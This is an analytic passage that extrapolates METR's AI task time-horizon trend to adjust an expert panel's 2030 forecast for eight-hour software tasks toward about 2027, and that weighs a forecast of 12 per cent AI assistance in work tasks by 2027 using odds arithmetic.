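In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success in 2030. The record that April was about 3.1 hours. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes log₂(8/3.1), or 1.37, doublings. METR (2026) gives the older trend as one doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach eight hours in just under ten months, around February 2027.

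This calculation assumes that time horizons at 80 per cent success grow as fast as those at 50 per cent, for which METR measured the trend. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* reports that both grow exponentially. The calculation also assumes that the starting figure is right. This is less certain, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If the true starting point was half as long and progress is half as fast, the date becomes January 2029, still earlier than the experts' forecast.

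A reasonable adjusted forecast is therefore 2027, with some chance of 2028 or 2029. The adjustment is based on a measured trend, not on the claim that people always underestimate AI. The same calculation gives about seven hours for the end of 2026. Todd had forecast six, and in October he thought that was on track.

On adoption, Todd forecasts that AI will help with 12 per cent of work tasks by 2027, taken here to mean the end of that year. Most forecasters had expected 4 per cent by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7 per cent, which is 1.45 times as high when both figures are converted to odds. Raising the odds of the new forecast by the same factor would give 16.5 per cent. But that correction rests on a single past result, which Todd already knew when he wrote that 12 per cent could still be on track, so there is no good reason to move the central forecast.

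The range should be wide, though. A rise from 5.7 to 12 per cent in two years is an increase of 0.81 in log-odds. At half that pace the share would reach about 8 per cent, and at one and a half times the pace about 17. The low figure would be plausible if companies run out of tasks they can hand to AI without reorganising, and the high one if models gain the abilities that Patel thinks they lack. These figures assume that nobody has to approve each new use. Where a regulator does, as with driverless cars, the central forecast should also be later.
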